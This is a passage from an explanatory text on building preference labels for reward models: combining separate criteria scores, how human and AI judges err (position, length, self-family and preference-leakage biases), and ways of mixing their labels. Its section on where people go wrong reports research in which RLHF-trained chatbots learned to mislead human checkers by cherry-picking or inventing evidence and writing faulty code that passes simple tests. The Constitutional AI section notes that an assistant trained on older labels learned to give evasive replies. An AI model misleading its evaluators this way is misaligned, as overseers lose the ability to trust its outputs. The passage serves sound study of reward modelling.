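A's total minus B's is 2w_I + w_C − 3w_F. With the first two weights at 1, A wins if the accuracy weight is below 1, B wins if it is above 1, and the two tie if it is exactly 1. A developer who changes the accuracy weight from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore reverses the label without anyone rereading either response. A small scoring error can also change the label. If the labeller had given A a 3 for accuracy, A would have won 13 to 12 under equal weights.

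Under the accuracy-first rule, the response with the higher accuracy score wins, and the other criteria matter only in a tie. This is attractive in medicine, where a well-explained wrong dose is worse than a poorly explained correct one. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the rule gives the same labels as a weighted sum in which accuracy has any weight above 8 and the other two criteria each have a weight of 1, because those two can contribute a difference of at most 8 points. With such a heavy weight on accuracy, a response scoring 1 for informativeness, 2 for coherence and 5 for accuracy would beat one scoring 5, 5 and 4, and "I don't know" could beat a full answer with one small error.

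A less strict rule sets a minimum accuracy score. A response that scores below 3 for accuracy loses to any response that scores 3 or higher, and a weighted sum decides the remaining cases. B still beats A, but the nearly perfect answer now beats the nearly empty one. This is probably a better default than the strict rule, although developers still have to choose the minimum.

### The schemes in use

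After rating the two responses, HelpSteer2's annotators also compared them directly. Nvidia released those comparisons later, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes them. The table shows the ratings and the comparisons alongside three other schemes.

| Scheme | Labeller | Separate criteria | How the winner emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | people | coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, on 7-point scales | one overall choice |
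| UltraFeedback (Cui and colleagues) | GPT-4 | instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, 1 to 5 | plain average |
| HelpSteer2 (Wang and colleagues) | people | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, 0 to 4 | higher helpfulness rating |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | people | same ratings as HelpSteer2 | direct choice, with a strength from 1 to 3 |
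| RAG-Reward (Zhang and colleagues) | o3-mini | hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution, each compared separately | overall choice after the separate ones |

The OpenAI project trained its reward model only on overall choices. The team used the separate scores to examine finished models, and found that training on human feedback had improved coverage more than the other qualities, a difference that overall preferences couldn't have revealed.

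UltraFeedback averages its four aspect scores with equal weight, but the aspects overlap. Cui and colleagues describe a helpful answer as useful and correct, so a factual error can lower the helpfulness score as well as the truthfulness score. When it does, accuracy has more influence than its nominal quarter. HelpSteer2's correctness scale also covers completeness, so a single number combines all of factual accuracy with much of informativeness, though tick-boxes beside the scale record whether the problem was false or missing information.

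The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators marked one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Wang and colleagues got the best results from these preference strengths by multiplying each pair's loss by its strength, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known winners, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. Subtracting the strength from the reward model's margin instead gave no gain. HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same scale and a short written reason, with no separate ratings.

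The small OpenAI reasoning model o3-mini labelled 35,000 training pairs of answers, business descriptions and news summaries for RAG-Reward. Its instructions were to weigh hallucination and comprehensiveness more heavily than verbosity and attribution, but they included no numerical weights. People who followed the same steps on 300 pairs picked the same winner as o3-mini 81% of the time, which is respectable. But the weights are implicit in how o3-mini applies the instructions, so nobody can check that they stay the same from one pair to the next.

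### The case for separate scores

Scoring informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy separately helps explain why human and AI labels disagree. Suppose a doctor prefers response B and an AI judge prefers response A, which contains a factual error. Overall labels show only the disagreement, but separate scores show whether the judge missed the error or noticed it and gave it less weight. This matters when developers pool the two kinds of label, because a missed error calls for better checking and a difference in weighting calls for different weights. Developers can also apply new weights to old scores, whereas with only overall judgements they would have to relabel the responses.

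Some evidence suggests that separate scores make better labels too. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of GPT-4's four aspect scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4, with the same additional human data in both. The model trained on averaged scores agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time across four test sets, compared with 69.9% for the other. About three-quarters of the difference came from WebGPT, a set of human-judged answers to questions, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. But GPT-4 received all four responses to a prompt together when it scored the aspects, and only one at a time when it gave the overall score, so access to the alternatives may have helped more than splitting the criteria.

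*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a stronger result from web search. Language models graded results on four criteria, and a further step combined the grades into one relevance label. Ranking search systems by these labels gave almost the same order as ranking them by human judgements, with a correlation of 0.99. A reward model trains on individual labels, though, and many of these can be wrong even when the ranking of systems is right, because the ranking averages over many judgements.

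### The case against

If the scores nearly always move together, collecting them separately adds little. The HelpSteer datasets can be used to check whether they do. The first two columns below give each criterion's correlation with overall helpfulness, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The last column gives agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 2023 figures come from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the first dataset in the series.

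| Criterion | Correlation, HelpSteer (2023) | Correlation, HelpSteer2 (2024) | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In the 2023 data, all four criteria together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone, which had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, explained about the same share, so the other three added almost nothing. By 2024 annotators were giving correctness and helpfulness nearly the same score. That may be sensible, since a wrong answer is rarely much use. It could also be a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a response influences every separate score. The correlation is consistent with either explanation.

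Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo more directly across 12 AI judges and 2,377 student essays, by looking for correlation between sub-scores beyond what the essays' real quality would explain. The judges showed halo, but there was no credible evidence that it was worse than in trained human raters, and scoring each quality in a separate call halved it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion as its main method for the same reason, though this takes several calls per response instead of one. Halo also varies among human raters. SummEval's crowd workers barely distinguished between its four criteria, while its experts rated them as separate qualities.

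Coherence is the least dependable of the three criteria. HelpSteer2's annotators began with an agreement of only 0.17 on it. The final figure of 0.43 overstates the improvement, because the team not only clarified the guidelines but also kept only the three annotators who agreed most on each response. On the same dataset, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found reliability of 0.40 to 0.68 for AI judges' coherence scores, compared with 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity. One likely cause is that modern models seldom write incoherent answers. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so there were few real differences for annotators to agree on.

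A rating can also look more exact than the judgement behind it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found that changing only the rating scale could shift the measured bias by up to 0.93 points when the models rated sentiment and toxicity. Such a shift cancels out in a comparison if it affects both responses equally, but it could decide the worked example above if it affects only one. Ratings can be too coarse as well. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

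Then there are the weights. To rank new responses with their reward model, the HelpSteer2 team used

0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence.

The team chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, the benchmark it also used to report its results. The weight on correctness is 1.8 times the weight on coherence as a result of this selection, not because anyone judged it to be that much more important. Correctness ratings also vary about twice as widely. Multiplying each weight by the spread of its ratings makes correctness about 3.5 times as influential as coherence, before counting the helpfulness term, which largely repeats correctness.

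A later comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference suggests that developers can do without the formula. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and one trained on all five ratings scored 92.4%. The gap is too small to prove that one rating is better, but the other four ratings didn't help on that test. For general chat, an overall preference marked with its strength is probably the better training label, with a separate accuracy check where errors would be serious.

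Developers who combine separate scores should compare A and B using scores from the same labeller. Sunkavalli found that AI judges with similar correlations to human scores could differ by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. If an AI judge scores one response and a person or another AI judge scores the other, the label could therefore reflect only which of them marks more harshly.

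## Human labels and AI labels: how each is made and where each errs

People and AI judges produce preference labels in different ways and make different mistakes, even though their labels look the same in a training file. Whether pooling the labels helps depends on how often each source is wrong and whether they are wrong about the same pairs.

### How people label a pair

Large developers usually buy human labels from specialist vendors. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training chatbots describes a typical contract of about $500,000, in which the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the two sides agree on goals and a method. Academic teams recruit from online marketplaces. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired native English speakers with perfect approval records through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and paid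 them a median of more than £13 an hour.

Written instructions can also affect human labels. One group of Hosking's workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group checked for listed errors, such as false claims and contradictions, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. When the error checkers also gave overall scores, those scores followed the listed errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list.

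The labeller then sees the prompt and both responses, ideally in random order and without model names, and records a choice on a scale. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, that forces a choice because it has no tie option. A tie option avoids arbitrary labels, but it lets a hurried labeller skip every hard comparison.

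Time and tools limit what a labeller can notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. They paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so people had some reason to be careful. People checking a computer program had ten minutes and could run it on their own test inputs.

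Most projects collect several labels for the same item. Hosking and colleagues gathered four ratings per response, plus extra ratings on 200 pairs to measure agreement. They also planted pairs in which one response answered a different prompt. Labellers rated that response lower more than 97% of the time, which suggests that nearly all of them were reading the text.

When labels conflict, the developer can take the majority label, ask a senior labeller, record a tie or drop the pair. For *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had three language researchers label 400 pairs, excluded one researcher under quality rules fixed in advance, and kept the 266 pairs on which the other two agreed. Dropping disputed pairs leaves cleaner labels but an easier set of pairs, so a reward model trained only on that set would get little training on close calls.

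### How an AI judge labels a pair

The AI judge's prompt contains much the same material that a human labeller sees: the criteria, the user's prompt, the two responses and the required verdict format. If a correct answer exists, the developer can add it as a reference. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini and master's students with reference answers labelled whether maths solutions were correct, and their labels matched 91% to 95% of the time across three sets of problems. A reference can also mislead the judge. HuatuoGPT's prompt, for instance, made similarity to the doctor's reply a criterion, which isn't the same as good advice.

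Developers often have the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict, so that the verdict can draw on it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds more structure. A model reads only the user's prompt and writes a weighted list of requirements. The judge marks each requirement as met, partly met or unmet, then separately scores the whole response out of ten. A short program checks anything countable, such as a word limit. With this procedure, Qwen3.5 35B's score on RewardBench 2 rose from 80.0 to 85.1. GPT-5 wrote the requirements, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger model.

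The judge then sees the same pair with the responses swapped. If it picks the same response both times, the developer keeps the verdict. Otherwise, the developer records a tie or discards the pair. Developers can also draw several verdicts for each order, which is useful even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 2.9% of one judge's verdicts flipped across ten runs on identical inputs at that setting. Developers can also combine votes from several judge models. With two orders, five samples per order and three models, one label takes 30 calls.

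All these verdicts can end up as a hard label, which names a winner, or as a probability. The probability may come from the share of votes or from the probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". If the judge gives A a 90% chance when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is p = 0.7, and the loss for the pair becomes

loss = −p · ln P(A beats B) − (1 − p) · ln P(B beats A).

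This loss is smallest when the reward model also gives A a 70% chance of winning. A hard label for A would keep pushing the margin between the two rewards up without limit. The soft label is an improvement only if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that its verdicts at 70% are right about 70% of the time.

### Random error, systematic error and taste

Some errors are random. A person's attention slips, or an AI judge happens to sample the wrong label, and a second attempt might well be right. Taking a majority vote over repeated labels reduces these errors. If labellers err independently on 20% of pairs, a majority of three errs on 10.4% and a majority of five on 5.8%.

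Systematic errors repeat in the same direction. A judge biased toward confident answers will keep choosing the confident answer when it labels the same pair again, and so will any other judge with the same bias. Adding these labels only makes the wrong choice look more certain. Systematic errors are also usually worse for a reward model than random errors, because the model can learn a consistent mistake.

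Labellers can disagree because their tastes differ, without either of them making an error. If two labellers disagree about whether a brisk answer is better than a friendly one, both may be reporting their preferences accurately. If they disagree about the year the Berlin Wall fell, at least one of them is wrong, and an encyclopaedia can settle it. Taking a majority vote on tone therefore discards the minority's preferences rather than correcting a mistake, as it would for the date.

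Asking labellers to judge the same pair again helps to separate guesses from consistent disagreements. A labeller who reverses a verdict was probably guessing. If two labellers repeat their opposite verdicts, either their tastes differ or one of them is making a systematic error, and the only way to distinguish these is to check the responses against the facts.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same response. Two people who never read the responses would also agree some of the time, so researchers often report a chance-corrected figure, Cohen's kappa:

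κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose a person and an AI judge label the same 100 pairs, and every pair has one longer and one shorter response.

| | Judge picks longer | Judge picks shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
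| Person picks longer | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Person picks shorter | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The person and the AI judge agree on 75 of 100 pairs. The person picks the longer response 80% of the time and the judge 75%, so they would agree by chance on 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 65%, of pairs. Cohen's kappa is then (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.29.

Most datasets, however, record the choice as "first" or "second", with the order shuffled. Each labeller picks each position about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and the same verdicts give a kappa of 0.50. Kappa corrects only for habits that show up in the recorded categories, so a shared preference for longer responses counts as genuine agreement.

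A judge that agrees with one person's labels on 75% of pairs may be close to the best possible result, so the remaining 25% are not necessarily the judge's errors. Suppose people all agree on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half. On the contested pairs, no judge can match a randomly chosen person more than half the time on average, so the highest possible agreement overall is 75%. Two people would agree with each other at the same rate.

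The ceiling on a judge's agreement with people depends on why people disagree. Suppose instead that every pair has a right answer, and each person independently misses it 15% of the time. Two people would again agree on about 75% of pairs, but a perfect judge would now match any one person on 85%. Researchers need several labels on each pair to distinguish the two causes, and a judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often those people agree with each other. Awuni's two remaining researchers agreed on 66.5% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. They could also declare a tie, which lowers chance agreement to about 35%.

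### Where people go wrong

People are poor at spotting false claims in confident prose. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models from 2023 answer in a cautious or an assertive tone. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses to estimate the true error rate.

| Tone of the response | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by the researchers |
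|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while the researchers found more. The researchers checked about 60 responses per tone, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between the workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The workers were told to look facts up, but they earned a fixed 60p per pair, and every search took time they could have spent on another pair.

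The planted pairs also revealed a halo effect. Workers marked the misplaced response as less factual and more self-contradictory, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a response false.

Training can make these weaknesses worse. Wen and colleagues had people check a small chatbot's answers before and after reinforcement learning. Training barely improved the answers' accuracy, but people approved of them more often. On questions with two possible answers, people's error rate in judging them rose from 40.8% to 48.2% when the reward model was trained on general chat preferences, and from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, when it was trained on human verdicts on such questions. On programming tasks, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The chatbots had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

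Labellers had three minutes to judge passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read them properly. The experiment therefore tested people who couldn't check everything, and better-paid labellers with more time might do better. The models used are now old, but newer models write more convincing text, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being weak.

Human labels contain ordinary mistakes as well. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviews cases where a model and the human annotators classified an argument differently. Of 35 apparent errors by o3-mini, 10 were the annotators' errors, and in 4 more neither side was right. Of 31 apparent errors by GPT-4o, the annotators were wrong in 13. Scoring an AI judge against human labels can therefore understate its accuracy. The review covered only disagreements, so it missed any mistakes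 that the model and the annotators shared.

### Where AI judges go wrong

Sensitivity to the order of the responses is the easiest fault to measure, because swapping two responses can't change which is better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, the lowest and highest rates among the four.

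The direction of the bias depended mainly on the prompt's layout, as judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1's reversals favoured the second summary by 3.6 to 1 when the article came at the end, and the first by 52 to 1 when it came at the start. The summaries in reversed pairs were barely more alike in wording or meaning than those in stable pairs. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't detect a difference in quality.

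Awuni and colleagues found an even higher rate in a panel of 2024 models: 55.4% of verdicts reversed, and 78.8% for Gemma 2. A judge choosing at random would reverse on only half the pairs, so any excess over 50% must come from position rather than noise. The direction and strength of the bias vary between judges, so no single correction will suit them all. The judges in Awuni's panel favoured the first response, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that three other judges favoured the second on news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second response in 794 of the 795 cases where its choice followed position, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 68 of 106.

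Judging each pair in both orders and dropping the verdicts that change removes many bad labels but leaves many others in place. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same after the swap, and on 47% to 51% where it changed. Zarei and colleagues let judges call a draw and had them assess each criterion before deciding, which together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

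A preference for length is harder to classify as an error, because the longer response is sometimes better. In the same study, the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then made the models rewrite each summary until a program confirmed that it was about a tenth of the article's length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the longer summaries may have been better, but the size of the drop suggests that much of their original advantage came from length itself.

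Judges also favour text from their own model family. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers when they are in fact the best. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues studied, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, look almost unbiased. The researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Each judge gave its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did, and the figure for both Qwen and Yi was 7.6.

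Familiarity explains part of this bias. Text from the judges' own family was about twice as predictable to them, token by token, and controlling for this cut the estimated effect by 61%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, shows that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are still slightly lenient towards responses from their own families.

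If both responses come from the same fine-tuned model, a judge's bias toward its own model family should mostly cancel out. This bias matters more for datasets such as ActiveUltraFeedback, where a Qwen judge compared answers from many models, including Qwen models.

### Preference leakage

A judge can give inflated scores to a model whose training data came from the judge or a related model, even if the judge and the scored model belong to different families. Li, Sun and colleagues call this "preference leakage" in their 2025 paper of that name.

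To measure the effect, the team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a small pretrained model on each set of answers, producing one student model per teacher. Each teacher then judged the students against each other. For a pair of teachers, the leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both. If each teacher picks its own student 60% of the time and the other student 40%, each student's average is 50% and the score is 20%.

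| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The data writer learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores come from the GPT and Gemini students. Almost no leakage occurred between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, perhaps because the two judges have similar preferences. The judges were close to chance at recognising their own students' writing, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a follow-up test, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style. The students had evidently picked up stylistic habits that the judges rewarded without identifying the source.

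Leakage was much weaker when the teachers supplied preference labels instead of example answers. Students trained by DPO on pairs labelled by each teacher had a score of 5.2%. This test is the closest of these to reward modelling, although the team didn't train a separate reward model.

For HuatuoGPT, ChatGPT wrote more than half of the fine-tuning items and then labelled all the response pairs. Its labels could have favoured whichever response sounded more like ChatGPT, which would work against the aim of making the model sound more like a doctor. Nobody tested for this, though having an unrelated judge label a sample of the pairs would have been enough to find out.

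### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Developers often treat agreement among several judges as a sign that a label is reliable. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* while building a reward model for grammar correction. They had GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compare pairs of corrected sentences, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed.

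Four people then labelled 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. At least three of the four agreed on 31 of the kept pairs, and the judges' choice matched theirs on 24 of these, or 77.4%. At least three agreed on only 19 of the discarded pairs, and the judges' majority choice matched theirs on 11, or 57.9%. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five, so the result is encouraging but weak. The pairs on which the judges were unanimous also seem to be easier, since people agreed with each other more often on those pairs.

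The same paper compares the judges with an existing set of human preferences, which gives a better idea of how independent the judges are. The three judges, each from a different company, matched the human choice on 75.5%, 76.0% and 80.5% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have matched the human choice about 87% of the time and a unanimous verdict about 98%. The actual figures were 79.0% for the majority, slightly less than the best single judge, and 83.1% for unanimous verdicts, so the judges were often wrong together. Some of those shared errors are probably mistakes in the human labels, which would count against all three judges at once.

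AI judges may also agree with one kind of human behaviour and not another. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. Four AI judges' rankings had little correlation with the vote rankings, with averages from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude. Models asked to write more engaging answers added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, those with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing tended to get more votes, while those with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer.

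The judges may still have been right. People vote for answers because they are funny, early or on their side, and a well-reasoned answer with few votes may be the better one. When 100 people compared AI answers directly with real ones, they preferred the AI answer 60.4% of the time, even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3% of comparisons. People's side-by-side choices differed from their votes, so a developer who wants an AI judge to match human preference has to decide which to match. Most preference datasets record the side-by-side choice.

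### Can one kind of label correct the other?

Developers mix human and AI labels because people and AI judges tend to make different kinds of mistakes. People get tired and skip fact checks that an AI judge with a reference answer can do easily. A careful person can ignore the order of the responses and the writing style of the judge's own model family, both of which influence AI judges. One source can correct the other only if they err on different pairs and the developer knows which to believe when they disagree.

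Suppose a person and a judge are each wrong on 20 of 100 pairs. The table compares independent errors with errors that often coincide.

| Per 100 pairs | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| They disagree, so one is wrong | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

When their errors overlap, the person and the judge agree on more pairs, 84 instead of 68, but the labels they agree on are less accurate. High agreement between human and AI labels can therefore be a sign of shared errors. Reviewing every disagreement would catch 16 of the person's 20 errors when the errors are independent, but only 8 when they overlap.

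*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about where the faults of human and AI labels overlap. The researchers rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as padding, flattery or list formatting, and asked people and models to choose between the two versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

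Human labels could help to correct AI judges' bias toward flattery. AI judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it only about half the time. Models also chose vague responses much more often than people did. Adding a second AI judge is a less reliable remedy. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a checker from the same model family reversed only a fraction of the harm caused by misleading cues, and which checker from another family worked best depended on the cue.

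On pairs that tested list formatting, by contrast, reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. In the reward models' training data, responses with a list beat responses without one 65.5% of the time. If a developer thinks the chatbot uses too many lists, adding more human or AI labels will probably make the problem worse.

People and AI judges partly share a preference for longer responses. Hosking's workers preferred longer responses until repetition set in, and OpenAI's summary labellers also favoured length. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges liked deliberately padded answers considerably more than people did. Human labels can probably correct the AI judges' preference for obvious padding, but they are less likely to help when the longer answer also contains a little more information, as most longer answers do.

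The most worrying bias that crowd workers and AI judges share is a preference for confident writing, which can hide factual errors. When both confidently choose the same wrong answer, their agreement makes the label look reliable, and a developer who reviews only disagreements will never see the pair. Finding such errors requires an independent check, such as a reference answer, a program that runs the code, or an expert with enough time to review a random sample of the labels that agree.

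## Ways of combining human and AI labels

A developer who can afford both human and AI labels has to decide who labels which pairs, and whether either labeller sees the other's work. Most projects use one or more of five arrangements, which rest on different assumptions about where people and AI judges make mistakes.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the labels | The reward model trains on human and AI labels without distinguishing them | People and AI judges apply roughly the same standard |
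| Divide by criterion | People judge some qualities and an AI judge handles the others | Each labeller is reliable on its own criteria, and few prompts involve both |
| Divide by difficulty | An AI judge labels everything, and people take over the pairs it is unsure about | The judge is less confident when it is wrong |
| Guide the AI judge | The judge sees human answers, comments or labelled examples | A human judgement about one response is a good guide to another |
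| Help the human labeller | People see search results, explanations or a suggested label before deciding | People use the help without copying it |

Pooling the human and AI labels into one training set is the simplest method, but whichever labeller produces more labels has more influence on the reward model. With 10,000 human labels and 90,000 AI labels, the reward model mostly learns the AI judge's preferences, unless the developer gives the human labels extra weight or corrects the AI labels statistically.

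### Human labels against AI labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It used Google models from 2023, which are weak by current standards. The human labels came from three public datasets in which people had chosen between responses. One had 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the other two had more than 40,000 comparisons each, for helpful and harmless dialogue. The large version of PaLM 2 labelled the same pairs, with each pair presented in both orders.

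The team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, both built on the smallest PaLM 2 model. They then trained a policy against each reward model, and people judged the policies' responses. This comparison is close to the fair test that nobody ran for HuatuoGPT and IvyGPT.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the fine-tuned model | 73% | 71% |
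| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the fine-tuned model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model accuracy, harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, the two policies performed equally well, including when people compared them directly. This is surprising, because the reward models trained on AI labels were clearly worse at predicting human choices. Part of that gap arose because the accuracy test used labels from the same datasets as the human training labels, which favored the reward models trained on human labels. Reward model accuracy was also a poor predictor of the final policy's quality. Lee and colleagues used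 different prompts to make two sets of AI labels for summaries. The set that produced the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%) produced the better policy, which people preferred 59% of the time.

The AI judge matched human choices on 78% of the summary pairs where the human labeller had been confident. The paper compares this with an estimate that human labellers agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison favours the judge because the pairs with confident labels are presumably easier.

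Lee and colleagues also tried pooling. They sampled new summaries from the fine-tuned model and from the policy trained on human labels, collected AI labels, and trained a reward model on the AI and human labels together. The resulting policy beat the fine-tuned model 71% of the time, while the policy trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that adding AI labels helped. It isn't clear whether the AI judge labelled the new summaries or the pairs that people had already labelled, because the appendix mentions both. If it labelled the existing pairs, the AI labels would have added only a second judgment of each pair and no new pairs.

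There was also little room for improvement, because the reward model trained on human labels already predicted human choices slightly more often than human labellers agreed with each other. The result is a reason not to expect much from adding AI labels to a large human dataset, but it may not apply to a developer with only 2,000 human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest adding far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's responses, but they tested neither approach.

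### Dividing by criterion: Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. In their earlier work, crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant had learned to avoid controversial questions altogether. The researchers would also have needed new human labels every time they changed their minds about what they wanted. With an AI judge, they could edit a written instruction and run the labelling again.

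In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowd workers had written to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant named an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it, and they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. The "constitution" is the list of about ten principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

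Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A judge model then answered a multiple-choice question about which response better followed one of the principles. Bai and colleagues mixed these AI labels with their human labels for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both.

Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using AI labels, because the evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion. People relabelling the same pairs under the new principles might have done as well as the AI judge.

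The harmless-dialogue result from Lee and colleagues, 88% against 76%, is not fully independent support for using AI labels here, because their human labels also came from Anthropic's earlier harmlessness data. Their evaluators rated each response only as harmful or harmless, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

Neither experiment shows that dividing the labels by criterion is better than pooling them. Bai and colleagues note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both criteria, and that they left out human harmlessness labels to show that the method worked without them.

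The division also means that no labeller weighs helpfulness against harm in the same pair. Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous. The helpfulness data favours a full answer, and the harmlessness data may favour a guarded one. The reward model's scores then depend on which standard it has learned to associate with the prompt's wording, and mistakes matter most on the prompts where the right standard is least clear. A developer can address this by having people compare responses to a set of borderline prompts, judging helpfulness and harm together.

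### Sending the uncertain cases to people

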